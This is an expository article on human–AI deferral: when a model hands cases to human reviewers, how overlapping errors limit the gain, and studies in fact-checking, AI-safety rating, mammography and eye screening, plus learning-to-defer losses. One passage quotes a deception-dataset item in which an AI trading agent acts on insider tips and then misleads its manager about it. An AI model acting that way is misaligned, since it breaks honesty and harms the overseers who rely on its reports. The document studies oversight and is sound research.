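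Faulty labels can also make a person and a model appear to fail on the same case, if the answer key rejects a valid answer that both give. When van Noord and Voors checked the answers first marked wrong, they found that 3 of Sol's 28 and 1 of the best human solver's 79 were valid alternatives.

Other causes affect only the model. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa" that over 80 percent of people find in spelling puzzles but language models miss more than 92 percent of the time. These words are in the models' vocabulary, so the models presumably fail to retrieve them under the puzzle's constraints. Such cases are ideal for deferral, provided the model's confidence is low.

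People may also have information that the model lacks. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) contrast an expert who reads the same X-ray as the AI with a clinician who has also examined the patient. The examination can make a scan that is ambiguous on its own quite easy for the clinician to interpret.

A single confidence score can't separate these causes. Suppose a moderation model is 60 percent confident about each of the comments below, and is right 60 percent of the time on each kind. The moderators' error rates are invented:

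| Why the comment is hard | Model error | Moderator error | Errors removed per 100 deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attached screenshot is too blurred to read | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Trained raters disagree about whether it breaks the rules | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| The insult is slang too new for the training data | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| It is abusive only in light of the thread, which the moderator can open | 40% | 10% | 30 |

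If there are 25 comments of each kind, deferring all 100 removes 15 errors. Deferring only the slang and the thread-dependent remarks removes about 16 with half as many reviews. The score can't be used to select those comments, because it is 60 percent for every comment.

The last row also depends on what the moderator's screen displays. If moderators, like the model, see the comment without its thread, their error rate on such comments might also be 40 percent. Deferring all 100 would then remove only 7 or 8 errors. The operator could double that gain by showing moderators the thread, without changing the model or its threshold.

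The score can also be high on cases where only the model fails, and then no person sees them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, with and without irrelevant text added to the problems. The models' own difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185), and the irrelevant text hurt performance most on problems they had rated easy. A rule that deferred the problems with the highest difficulty ratings would leave many of these failures with the model.

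### Measurements on the same items

The Dutch puzzles allow a direct estimate of the covariance, because three people answered each of the 200 test items. Sol's error rate was 27.5 percent on the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, and 4.7 percent on the 57 that all three solved. People were wrong 46 percent of the time overall. Combining the error rates that van Noord and Voors report for each group of puzzles gives the human error rate on the puzzles that each model gets wrong:

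| Model | Model accuracy | Human error on the model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 5.1% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 88.8% | 71% |

The weakest model fails on almost every puzzle, so its errors barely help predict which puzzles people find hard. Sol makes few errors, and they are concentrated on puzzles that people also miss. If a perfect rule deferred exactly those errors to one of these people, that person would correct only 29 percent of them. Replacing a model with a better one may therefore leave reviewers with cases on which they do worse than their past record suggests.

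This is one task with 200 items and volunteer solvers, so I don't expect the percentages to carry over to, say, radiology. The overlap is far from total, since Sol solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that all three people failed. Many human failures were blanks, including 47 of the 79 answers first marked wrong for the best human solver. A deferral system could at least detect a blank and send the case elsewhere.

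Other studies also find that people and models partly share difficulties, though many measure this too coarsely to help with deferral. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and language-model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. This compares difficulty across tasks, but an operator needs to know whether people and models make errors on the same cases within a task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranks seven sentence structures by difficulty and finds that model rankings correlate with the human ranking at up to 0.929, the figure for OpenAI's o4-mini. The rankings differ mainly on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation and are relatively harder for the models.

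*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) compares models with people on both individual sentences and the averages of six experimental conditions. Larger models agreed with people more than smaller ones did on individual sentences, but only about as well on the averages. This fits the Dutch results, and the averages alone would not have shown the difference.

Two models may share more errors than a model and a person do, which is a reason to prefer human reviewers over a second model. In the spelling puzzles, difficulty correlated more strongly between models (0.457 on average) than between any model and people, although *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the two comparisons used different units.

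### When correlated errors still allow a gain

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, Byun and Wilder (2026) study how much correlation a person can tolerate and still benefit from an AI's answer. The person has their own estimate of an unknown quantity and receives a second one from an AI. If they know exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, the AI helps whenever it adds any information. Usually they don't know how good the AI is on a new task. Byun and Wilder therefore look for conditions under which some way of using its estimate is guaranteed to reduce the expected squared error at every level of AI quality the person considers possible.

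Let $\delta$ be the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth in that range, and $\gamma$ the highest covariance between the two parties' errors. If $\delta$ is positive and the errors have zero or negative correlation, a guaranteed gain exists. With positively correlated errors, it exists only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the human's error}}{\text{variance of the human's estimate}}$$

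The fraction is the share of variation in the human's estimate that is noise. If it is one half and $\delta$ is 0.6, then $\gamma$ must be below 0.3. The fraction is smaller for a more accurate human, so less shared error is tolerable. These formulas assume normally distributed errors, but Byun and Wilder prove that negatively dependent errors also allow a guaranteed gain in a broader class of models.

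On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors of people and of GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.963. Combining the two forecasts gave no measurable improvement over a calibrated version of the human forecast. Part of this correlation is due to the task, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast misses in the same direction. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216, and combining the predictions reduced squared error by about 3 percent.

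Byun and Wilder also tried to lower the correlation by changing the prompt. Asking the model for contrarian reasoning lowered it to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the social science experiments, the only case in which a prompt turned a positive correlation negative. The reduction in error on those experiments grew to about 6 percent.

These conditions are about combining two answers to the same case, so they don't carry over directly to deferral. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes deferral, which delegates each case to one party, from its own theory of joint decisions, which requires both judgments. In that theory, the pair beats each party alone only if one can recognise and correct the other's errors. Under deferral, nobody corrects the model on the cases it keeps.

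Uncorrelated errors are much less useful to a team that defers cases than to one that combines estimates. If two estimates have independent errors of the same expected size on every case, averaging them halves the expected squared error, but choosing one of them does not reduce it. Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease affects 0.1 percent of patients, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A positive result from either one alone means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If their evidence is independent and both are positive, the chance is 83.1 percent, perhaps enough to justify treatment. If the system passed the case to the doctor and discarded the AI's result, the estimated chance would stay at 6.5 percent.

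Overlap between human and model errors does not necessarily hurt deferral. The gain from deferring a given set of cases depends on the human and model error rates on those cases, not on whether the errors coincide. If the deferral rule uses only the input, correlation between the errors within a case therefore does not affect the gain.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap in information as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. If a doctor has seen everything the AI has seen and has also examined the patient, the overlap is 100 percent. The AI's answer is then worthless to the doctor as advice, but the doctor is an excellent person to defer to, because the examination can settle cases that the AI can't.

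## How accurate people were on the cases handed to them

To measure $h_D$, researchers need real people to answer the same cases as the model. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) points out that most papers on learning to defer simulate the people instead. Two studies of AI oversight collected real answers from paid raters, who judged the outputs of AI systems. In the first, deferral gave the team only about a quarter of the improvement that perfect reviewers would have brought. In the second, the team did slightly worse on average than the more accurate of the two parties alone.

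### Checking facts when the AI is unsure

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences were factually accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the study treats their majority verdict as correct.

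The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searches the web, quotes evidence and reaches a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. The human reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. They could also search the web, but they were not selected for fact-checking skill. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average, and the most common rating counted as the human answer.

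The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences and the human majority vote on 80.6 percent. Jain and colleagues then deferred the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The error rates below follow from their figures:

| Sentences | Number | AI error | Human error (majority vote) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept by the AI | 1,638 | 7.7% | 17.8% |
| Deferred | 280 | 39.5% | 28.7% |
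| All | 1,918 | 12.3% | 19.4% |

People made more errors on the deferred sentences than on the rest, but the AI's error rate rose much more steeply. As a result, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the deferred sentences.

Deferring 14.6 percent of the sentences therefore raised accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. Perfect reviewers would have added 0.146 × 39.5, or 5.8 points, for an accuracy of 93.5 percent. The realised share, $1 - h_D/m_D$, is about 27 percent. In terms of errors, the model's own curve falls from 12.3 to 7.7 percent, while team risk falls only to 10.7 percent. An operator who used the raters' average error rate would have predicted a gain of 2.9 points, nearly twice the real one. (An appendix gives 84.7 percent for the overall accuracy of the same majority vote. With that figure the prediction would be even further off.)

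Two features of the design probably make the result look better than it would in deployment. First, Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which they list as a key limitation. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one value, though its size might. Second, each "reviewer" was a panel. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the deferred set took roughly 1,540 ratings, and the team made about 30 fewer errors. In a later wave of the study, individual raters were right on 67.3 percent of the deferred sentences. With one such rater per sentence, the team would have reached only 88.7 percent accuracy.

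### What helped the raters, and for how long

The AI had already gathered web evidence on every sentence, so Jain and colleagues tried showing its output to the raters. This could have made the raters less accurate, because the AI was less accurate than they were on these sentences. The researchers divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its judgments of accuracy and its confidence.

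Here is how individual raters did on the 280 deferred sentences in three of the groups:

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is calculated from the other two in its row.) Only search results with evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made almost no difference. Raters who saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts scored lowest, at 64.9 percent, though not significantly below the unaided group.

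Jain and colleagues say raters over-rely on the AI when they do worse with its help than without it on sentences it got wrong. They found over-reliance when the AI's judgment came with either its reasoning or its confidence score. Showing the judgment alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. With a cash bonus for accuracy, raters who saw the judgments and reasoning still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

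Because the AI defers its hardest cases, its verdict is a poor guide for the people who review them. The AI was wrong on less than 8 percent of the sentences it kept, so a rater who followed it on those would rarely be wrong, but it was wrong on four in ten of the sentences it deferred. A form of assistance can therefore do well in a trial on all cases without helping the people who review the deferred ones.

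Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to measure how evidence affected the whole team, so they reopened the evidence condition to the entire pool, including people who had taken part before. The majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of the deferred sentences, and the team's accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. Some of these raters had more practice than those in the first wave, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the rise.

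A third wave suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first wave. On the deferred sentences, they improved from 67.3 percent in the second wave to 74.1 percent. Evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing these experienced raters everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0 percent, although the same help had been harmless on average for beginners.

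The results can be put side by side, with the realised share and two of the other figures (88.7 and 78 percent) calculated from the published ones:

| Who reviewed the 280 sentences | Right on those sentences | Team accuracy | Realised share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unaided rater, second wave | 67.3% | 88.7% | 17% |
| Unaided panel, first wave | 71.3% | 89.3% | 27% |
| One unaided rater, third wave | 74.1% | 89.7% | 34% |
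| Unaided panel, third wave | about 78% | 90.3% | 45% |
| Panel with evidence, some with practice | 84.5% | 91.3% | 61% |
| Perfect reviewers | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

Every row has the same AI, threshold and deferred sentences, and the same curve for the model itself. Only the reviewing changed, and the realised share rose from 17 to 61 percent.

### Eight tasks that people and models both found hard

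The fact-checking results cover only one task, and perhaps a favourable one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a project Rishub Jain also led, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets related to AI safety. In some, raters decided whether a message from an AI was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others tested factual and cultural knowledge. The study used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

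Unaided people were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, on 65.3 percent. Their answers combined as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7 percent the "opportunity", because on those items a human answer would correct an error by the model. The 15.5 percent is the "risk", where a human answer would replace a correct one. Write $Z = 1$ for a deferred item, $H = 1$ if the people are right and $A = 1$ if the model is. Then

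$$\text{gain} = P(Z=1, H=1, A=0) - P(Z=1, H=0, A=1)$$

This is another form of $d\,(m_D - h_D)$, because the items that both parties get right or both get wrong cancel out. Deferring every item would capture the whole opportunity but incur the whole risk, and accuracy would fall by 2.8 points. An ideal router, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would capture the whole opportunity with none of the risk and reach 78.0 percent accuracy.

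Even an ideal router would fall far short of a perfect reviewer, because people were right on only 36.7 percent of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76 percent of those it got right. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13 percent of all items, but both were wrong on 22 percent. This overlap reduced the share of items that Sonnet got wrong and people got right from 21.7 to 12.7 percent.

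Each model would have done worse paired with the other model than with people. On the test items, correctness correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 0.41 between people and either model. An ideal router choosing between the two models would have reached 74.9 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for Gemini with people and 79.1 percent for Sonnet with people.

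Shi and colleagues then tried to achieve this potential gain with three rules that an operator could use. One takes the more confident party's answer. Another defers when the model's confidence is below a fitted threshold. The third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each party is to be right. They tested the rules in 260 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of people with a model. Even with the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

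With Gemini, the fitted threshold deferred only 54 of 3,163 test items, which yielded 15 of the 418 corrections people could have made. With Sonnet, it deferred about a tenth of the items, and the resulting gain of 0.7 points was not statistically significant. Dividing that gain by the deferred share suggests that people were about 7 points more accurate than Sonnet on the items they received. This advantage is smaller and much less certain than the 10.8 points in the fact-checking study.

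### Fewer corrections from people with AI help

Shi and colleagues also gave raters two kinds of AI help. In "Top-N" assistance, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without showing its confidence. In "iterative subtask delegation", Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

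Neither candidate answers nor subtasks changed raters' average accuracy much. It was 62.5 percent unaided, 61.7 percent with candidate answers and 64.5 percent with subtasks. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent when raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent when they worked through Gemini's subtasks. Raters improved on the items the model got right, which needed no correction.

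When raters see candidate answers, their own accuracy falls by less than one point, but the loss for deferral is much larger. The share of items that deferral could correct shrinks to about 7 percent (34.7 percent × 0.206), and the ideal router's accuracy falls from 78.0 to about 72.4 percent.

One item from a deception dataset, which a router would have handed to a human, shows the effect. An AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted directly on them. The dataset labels this message not deceptive because it discloses the tips. Sonnet and Gemini called it deceptive, but the model's confidence was low enough for deferral. Three unaided raters all got the item right, while three raters who saw the candidate answers all got it wrong, even though the candidates included the right answer.

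These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments in the fact-checking study, because Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models had it on two of the datasets. This may help explain why candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a dataset of questions to look up on the web.

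A difference in the number of raters per item nearly caused a separate error. Because of some early data, the unaided condition had about seven answers per question on FACTS, while the assisted conditions had three. A larger panel votes more accurately, so unaided people looked better than they were until Shi and colleagues removed the extra data. The same mistake is easy to make when estimating $h_D$ if a panel answers the test cases but a single reviewer will answer the real ones.

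### Why deferral gained more in one study than in the other

The results differ partly because they use different baselines. Jain and colleagues compared the team with the AI alone, whereas the average of −0.3 points compares it with either the AI or people, whichever did better on each dataset. On the household robot tasks, Sonnet scored 78.3 percent and people scored 84.7 percent, so a rule that reached 79.3 percent is 1.0 point better than Sonnet but 5.4 points worse than people. Compared with Sonnet alone, deferring to unaided people gained up to 0.9 points over all test items and up to 5.0 points on FACTS, the closest match to the earlier study.

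The second study found gains over the model, but they were mostly small, and an easily checked task didn't guarantee them. On FACTS, the three rules ended up between 0.8 points worse and 0.4 points better than Gemini alone. Gemini scored 89.2 percent on that task and people scored 80.4 percent, roughly the same gap as between the AI and the raters in the first study.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. Jain and colleagues sampled ordinary chatbot output, and the AI judged most of it confidently and correctly. It was unusually weak on the small group of sentences where its confidence was low. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with room for improvement, so they kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70 percent. That gives people more errors to correct, but it also favours tasks on which a model can be confident and wrong.

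With the household robot, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers agreed on the wrong verdict for 39 unsafe instructions that people correctly refused. The rule that compares confidence kept Sonnet's answer on all 39. Across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, a rule of this kind and two versions of a router that reads only the question all missed the same corrections, about 59 percent of the human corrections available. On the other five datasets, the corrections that all three missed made up only 3 or 4 percent.

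The first study also measured confidence more finely, using about 33 usable runs per sentence, while the second drew five answers per item. With only five answers, a model that is wrong 80 percent of the time on an item will often look unanimous. Another measure, the model's stated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where chance is 0.5. Sonnet's figure means that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 percent of the time. Rescaling the scores improved their overall calibration but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

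A score that identifies the model's errors may not identify the cases on which people do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and counted who was right when Sonnet and the people disagreed. In the cultural knowledge dataset, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times, but in a set of reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times.

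Both studies used lay raters from the same website, so expertise probably explains little of the difference. The first study's panels were nearly twice as large, and its raters were told to research each sentence online, while most of the second study's instructions didn't say whether raters could search. But on the household tasks, the raters were already more accurate than either model and most of their corrections went unused, so better raters would not have helped much without a better way of deciding when to ask them.

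### Radiologists on the scans an AI was unsure about

Lay raters' accuracy may be a poor guide to that of professionals. Deferral has a longer history in medical imaging. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a paper on brain scans, traces that history to two earlier lines of work. In decision referral, a mammography model defers the exams it reads with low confidence to radiologists. Complementarity-driven deferral (CoDoC) learns when to rely on a model rather than a clinician.

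A more recent Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested the first approach on 41,469 breast screening exams from 2003 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each exam at the time. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, the researchers set thresholds on half of the exams and tested them on the other half. The AI was uncertain about 61.9 percent of the exams, which went to the two radiologists. It decided the rest alone.

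The AI was weaker at telling cancers from healthy breasts on the exams it deferred (AUROC 0.87) than on those it kept (0.96). Verboom said in an interview that the radiologists "also made more mistakes" on the deferred exams (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). The radiologists still detected more of the cancers in those exams than the AI would have at the same false-positive rate. On the exams the AI kept, it found 85.4 percent of the cancers and the radiologists found 88.9 percent.

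The combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and called back 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when radiologists read every exam. The team did about as well as the radiologists alone, and the radiologists read 38 percent fewer exams. The high deferral rate limited how far $h_D$ could be from their average. When 62 percent of cases go to people, their error rate on those cases can be at most 1.6 times their average over all cases (1/0.619). In the fact-checking study, where 14.6 percent of cases were deferred, the error rate on those cases could in principle have been 100 percent, or about five times the average.

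The radiologists made these readings years before the experiment, so they couldn't react to knowing that an AI had deferred an exam to them. That may matter, because *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites a finding that clinicians miss more diagnoses when told that a model abstained than when they have no model.

Sun and colleagues tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays, using real readings by radiologists for 14 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, which was right 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for the AI. A trained rule that chose between the two also scored 92.0 percent, so deferring was no more accurate than using the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect the rule overfitted the small dataset.

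Adding a third option, the same radiologists with the AI's output in front of them, raised accuracy to 97.5 percent, with 38.2 percent of cases going to people. The paper doesn't report the readers' accuracy on those cases, but the whole team erred on 2.5 percent of all cases. Even if the readers made all of those errors, they would have erred on 6.5 percent of their cases (2.5/38.2), less than the unaided readers' average of 8.1 percent.

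However, the improvement is surprisingly large. The rule did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it must have treated every X-ray alike for a given finding. The three readers each average about 92 percent, so their strengths would need to differ greatly across the 14 findings for the team to reach 97.5 percent. It is odd that the rule with two options gained nothing, because the AI and the unaided radiologists also differed from one finding to another.

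## Choosing which cases to defer

Most of the systems described so far deferred the cases on which the model was least confident. This is a sensible way to find the model's errors, but it doesn't account for the reviewers' errors, and reviewers can end up spending time on cases where they do little good.

### Two rules with the same review budget

A confidence threshold ranks cases by the model's chance of error, $m(x)$. A comparative rule ranks them by $m(x) - h(x)$, the model's chance of error minus the reviewer's. Suppose there are two groups of 100 cases, and the reviewers have time for 100 reviews:

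| Group | Model error | Human error | Errors removed by deferring it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| B | 25% | 5% | 20 |

The threshold defers group A, where the model is weakest. The comparative rule defers group B and removes ten times as many errors.

Like the oracle metric for comment moderation, the model's own curve ranks these two rules in the wrong order. Without reviewers, the model errs on 65 of the 200 cases, or 32.5 percent. Deferring A lowers selective risk to 25 percent but team risk only to 31.5 percent. Deferring B raises selective risk to 40 percent, because the model keeps its worst cases, but lowers team risk to 22.5 percent.

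The two rules agree whenever $m(x) - h(x)$ rises with $m(x)$. In the 1,000-case example, the difference is −1 point on easy cases, 2 on medium and 10 on hard, so both rules defer the hard cases first. A threshold can therefore work well without any information about the reviewers if human error rises more slowly than model error. It did in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. The comparative rule helps when reviewers are good at some of the model's uncertain cases and bad at others, as with the new slang and blurred screenshots in the moderation example.

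Its drawback is that someone has to estimate $h(x)$. With 20 past human answers on group A cases, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking when the true differences are small.

### Sharing eye photographs between doctors and an algorithm

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tried both kinds of rule on photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to spot diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels from high blood sugar) severe enough to need a specialist.

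They treat deferral as a way to spend a fixed budget of doctors' effort. A planner splits the cases into a set $S$ for the algorithm and a set $T$ for the doctors, then gives each case in $T$ an amount of effort $k_x$, such as the number of doctors who look at it. If $h(x,k)$ is the human error rate on case $x$ after $k$ units of effort, and $B$ is the budget, the problem is

$$\min \; \sum_{x \in S} m(x) + \sum_{x \in T} h(x, k_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B$$

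An exact solution would require knowing the error rate of every case at every level of effort. Raghu and colleagues simplify by giving all cases in $T$ the same effort. If the budget allows one reading per photograph and the algorithm handles half the photographs, each remaining photograph gets two readings. They then compute a triage score, $h(x,k) - m(x)$, for each photograph and automate those with the highest scores, trying different values for the share automated.

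Each test photograph had grades from many individual doctors and an adjudicated grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Raghu and colleagues took the adjudicated grade as the truth and defined human error on a photograph as the share of individual doctors who disagreed with it. The algorithm's raw scores were poorly calibrated, so they estimated its error by repeating a procedure 2,000 times. Each time, they drew one doctor's grade at random for every photograph, counted the referrals, and had the algorithm refer the same number, starting from its highest scores. The algorithm's error on a photograph was the share of repetitions in which it got that photograph wrong. By these measures, the doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5 percent of the photographs.

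A working system can't compute either number, since both depend on the adjudicated grade, so Raghu and colleagues trained two small neural networks to predict them from the image. One predicted whether the algorithm's output would disagree with the doctors' grades. The other predicted whether the doctors who graded a photograph, if split into two halves, would disagree with each other. Disagreement is an imperfect stand-in for error, because if every doctor overlooks the same faint lesion, they all agree and the photograph counts as easy.

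The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5 percent and the algorithm's 4 percent. With the best triage, the error rate fell to roughly 3.5 percent. Even though the algorithm was better on average, giving some photographs back to doctors cut the error rate by about one eighth compared with the algorithm alone. The improvement came partly from choosing the right photographs and partly from having more doctors read each deferred photograph. Automating the rest freed doctors for these extra readings, and a majority vote of several doctors is more accurate than one doctor's reading.

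A simpler score, based only on how close the algorithm's predicted probability was to one half, also beat both the doctors alone and the algorithm alone, though by less than the two networks did. Ranking the photographs by the actual difference in error, which no real system could do, was significantly better still. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better triage might now improve results more than better diagnosis. The gap between the ideal ranking and the others probably overstates the achievable improvement, because the ideal ranking uses the same grades it is scored on, including their random noise.

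They also looked for photographs that the algorithm could safely keep instead of deferring. Ranking by uncertainty found a set with no errors that made up 35 percent of the data, and the two networks raised this to 44 percent. The result was more fragile on a second, noisier dataset, where two badly ranked photographs in one of three training runs cut the error-free share from 24 to 10 percent.

### Training a rule to defer

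Raghu and colleagues trained their algorithm first and considered the doctors afterwards. Learning to defer usually trains the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. It aims to minimise Madras and colleagues' system loss, which is the team risk when every error counts as 1.

That loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, but most small steps don't change the number of errors, so the count doesn't show which way to move. Researchers therefore replace it with a smooth "surrogate" loss. Madras and colleagues used one in which the system defers with some probability, which training can adjust gradually. In a later test on small images, a system trained this way learned never to defer. The model's training loss kept falling towards zero while the human's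 stayed the same, so keeping every case always appeared to give a lower loss.

That test comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, who treat deferral as one more class. If there are $K$ possible answers, the network has $K+1$ outputs, which it converts into positive shares $p$ that add up to 1. For a training case whose right answer is $y$, the loss is

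$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{human right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term is small when the right answer has a large share. The second term applies only if the human got this case right, and it is small when deferral has a large share. After training, the system defers whenever deferral has the largest share.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a network able to represent any function, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising team risk itself. To see why, let $q_y$ be the probability that $y$ is the right answer given the input, and let $a = 1 - h(x)$ be the probability that the human is right. The average loss is smallest when

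$$p_y = \frac{q_y}{1+a}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

The denominators are equal, so deferral has the largest share exactly when $a$ exceeds every $q_y$. The system therefore defers when the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the human is right 90 percent of the time, the answers' shares are 0.32 and 0.21 and deferral's share is 0.47, so the system defers. If the human is right half the time, the shares are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the model answers.

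Consistency guarantees less in practice than it seems to, because real data and real networks are limited. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which the human is perfect on the larger group and the model can only separate the classes with a straight line. A line fitted to all the data fits neither group well, so it is better to fit the line to the smaller group alone and defer the larger group to the human. In 200 simulated datasets of this kind, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 points on average, but only with a variant of the loss that drops the first term on cases the human gets right. The version with the consistency proof matched separate training.

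Verma and Nalisnick found a different problem with the same loss. Rearranging the formula for $p_{\text{defer}}$ gives an estimate of the human's chance of being right:

$$a = \frac{p_{\text{defer}}}{1 - p_{\text{defer}}}$$

At the exact minimum of the training loss, $p_{\text{defer}}$ never exceeds one half, but training rarely gets there. If $p_{\text{defer}}$ is 0.6, the implied probability that the human is right is 150 percent, which is impossible. In a test with a simulated human and 10,000 images, 39.4 percent of the estimates of this probability were above 1. The system may still defer the right cases, but an operator needs valid probabilities to rank them by $m(x) - h(x)$ or to weigh the gain from a review against its cost.

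Their fix gives each output its own yes-or-no question, so the deferral output directly estimates a probability between 0 and 1 that the human is right. This version is also consistent. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 7.58 to 3.01 percent.

### How hard the problem is

The simplest kind of model divides cases with a flat boundary, and if a perfect boundary exists, a computer can find one efficiently. Mozannar and colleagues prove that when such a model is paired with a deferral rule of the same kind, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even if a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most theorists believe.

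The proof uses a human who always answers "no", so the team answers "yes" only if the rule assigns the case to the model and the model outputs "yes". The "yes" cases therefore lie on the right side of two flat boundaries at once, and finding two such boundaries from examples is known to be hard.

This is a result about the worst case, so it doesn't rule out methods that usually work. Mozannar and colleagues offer two. The first is exact, and turns the task into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form for optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. The obstacle is that the error count multiplies two unknowns, whether the system keeps a case and whether the model gets it wrong. Let $s$ be 1 if the system defers the case and $t$ be 1 if the model is wrong. Because both are 0 or 1,

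$$(1-s)\,t = \max(0,\; t - s)$$

and a linear program can handle the right-hand side. The program finds the pair with the fewest errors on the training data, and an operator can add a cap on the number of reviews as one more constraint. It becomes too slow on large datasets.

The second method is a new surrogate loss:

$$-2 \log\big(p_y(x) + \mathbb{1}[\text{human right}]\; p_{\text{defer}}(x)\big)$$

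Suppose the human is right about a case, and the network gives 0.90 to deferral and only 0.05 to the right answer. The system will defer, so the team will be right. The new loss is about 0.1, but the 2020 loss is about 3.1 because its first term is large whenever the model fails to fit a case, even if the system defers that case.

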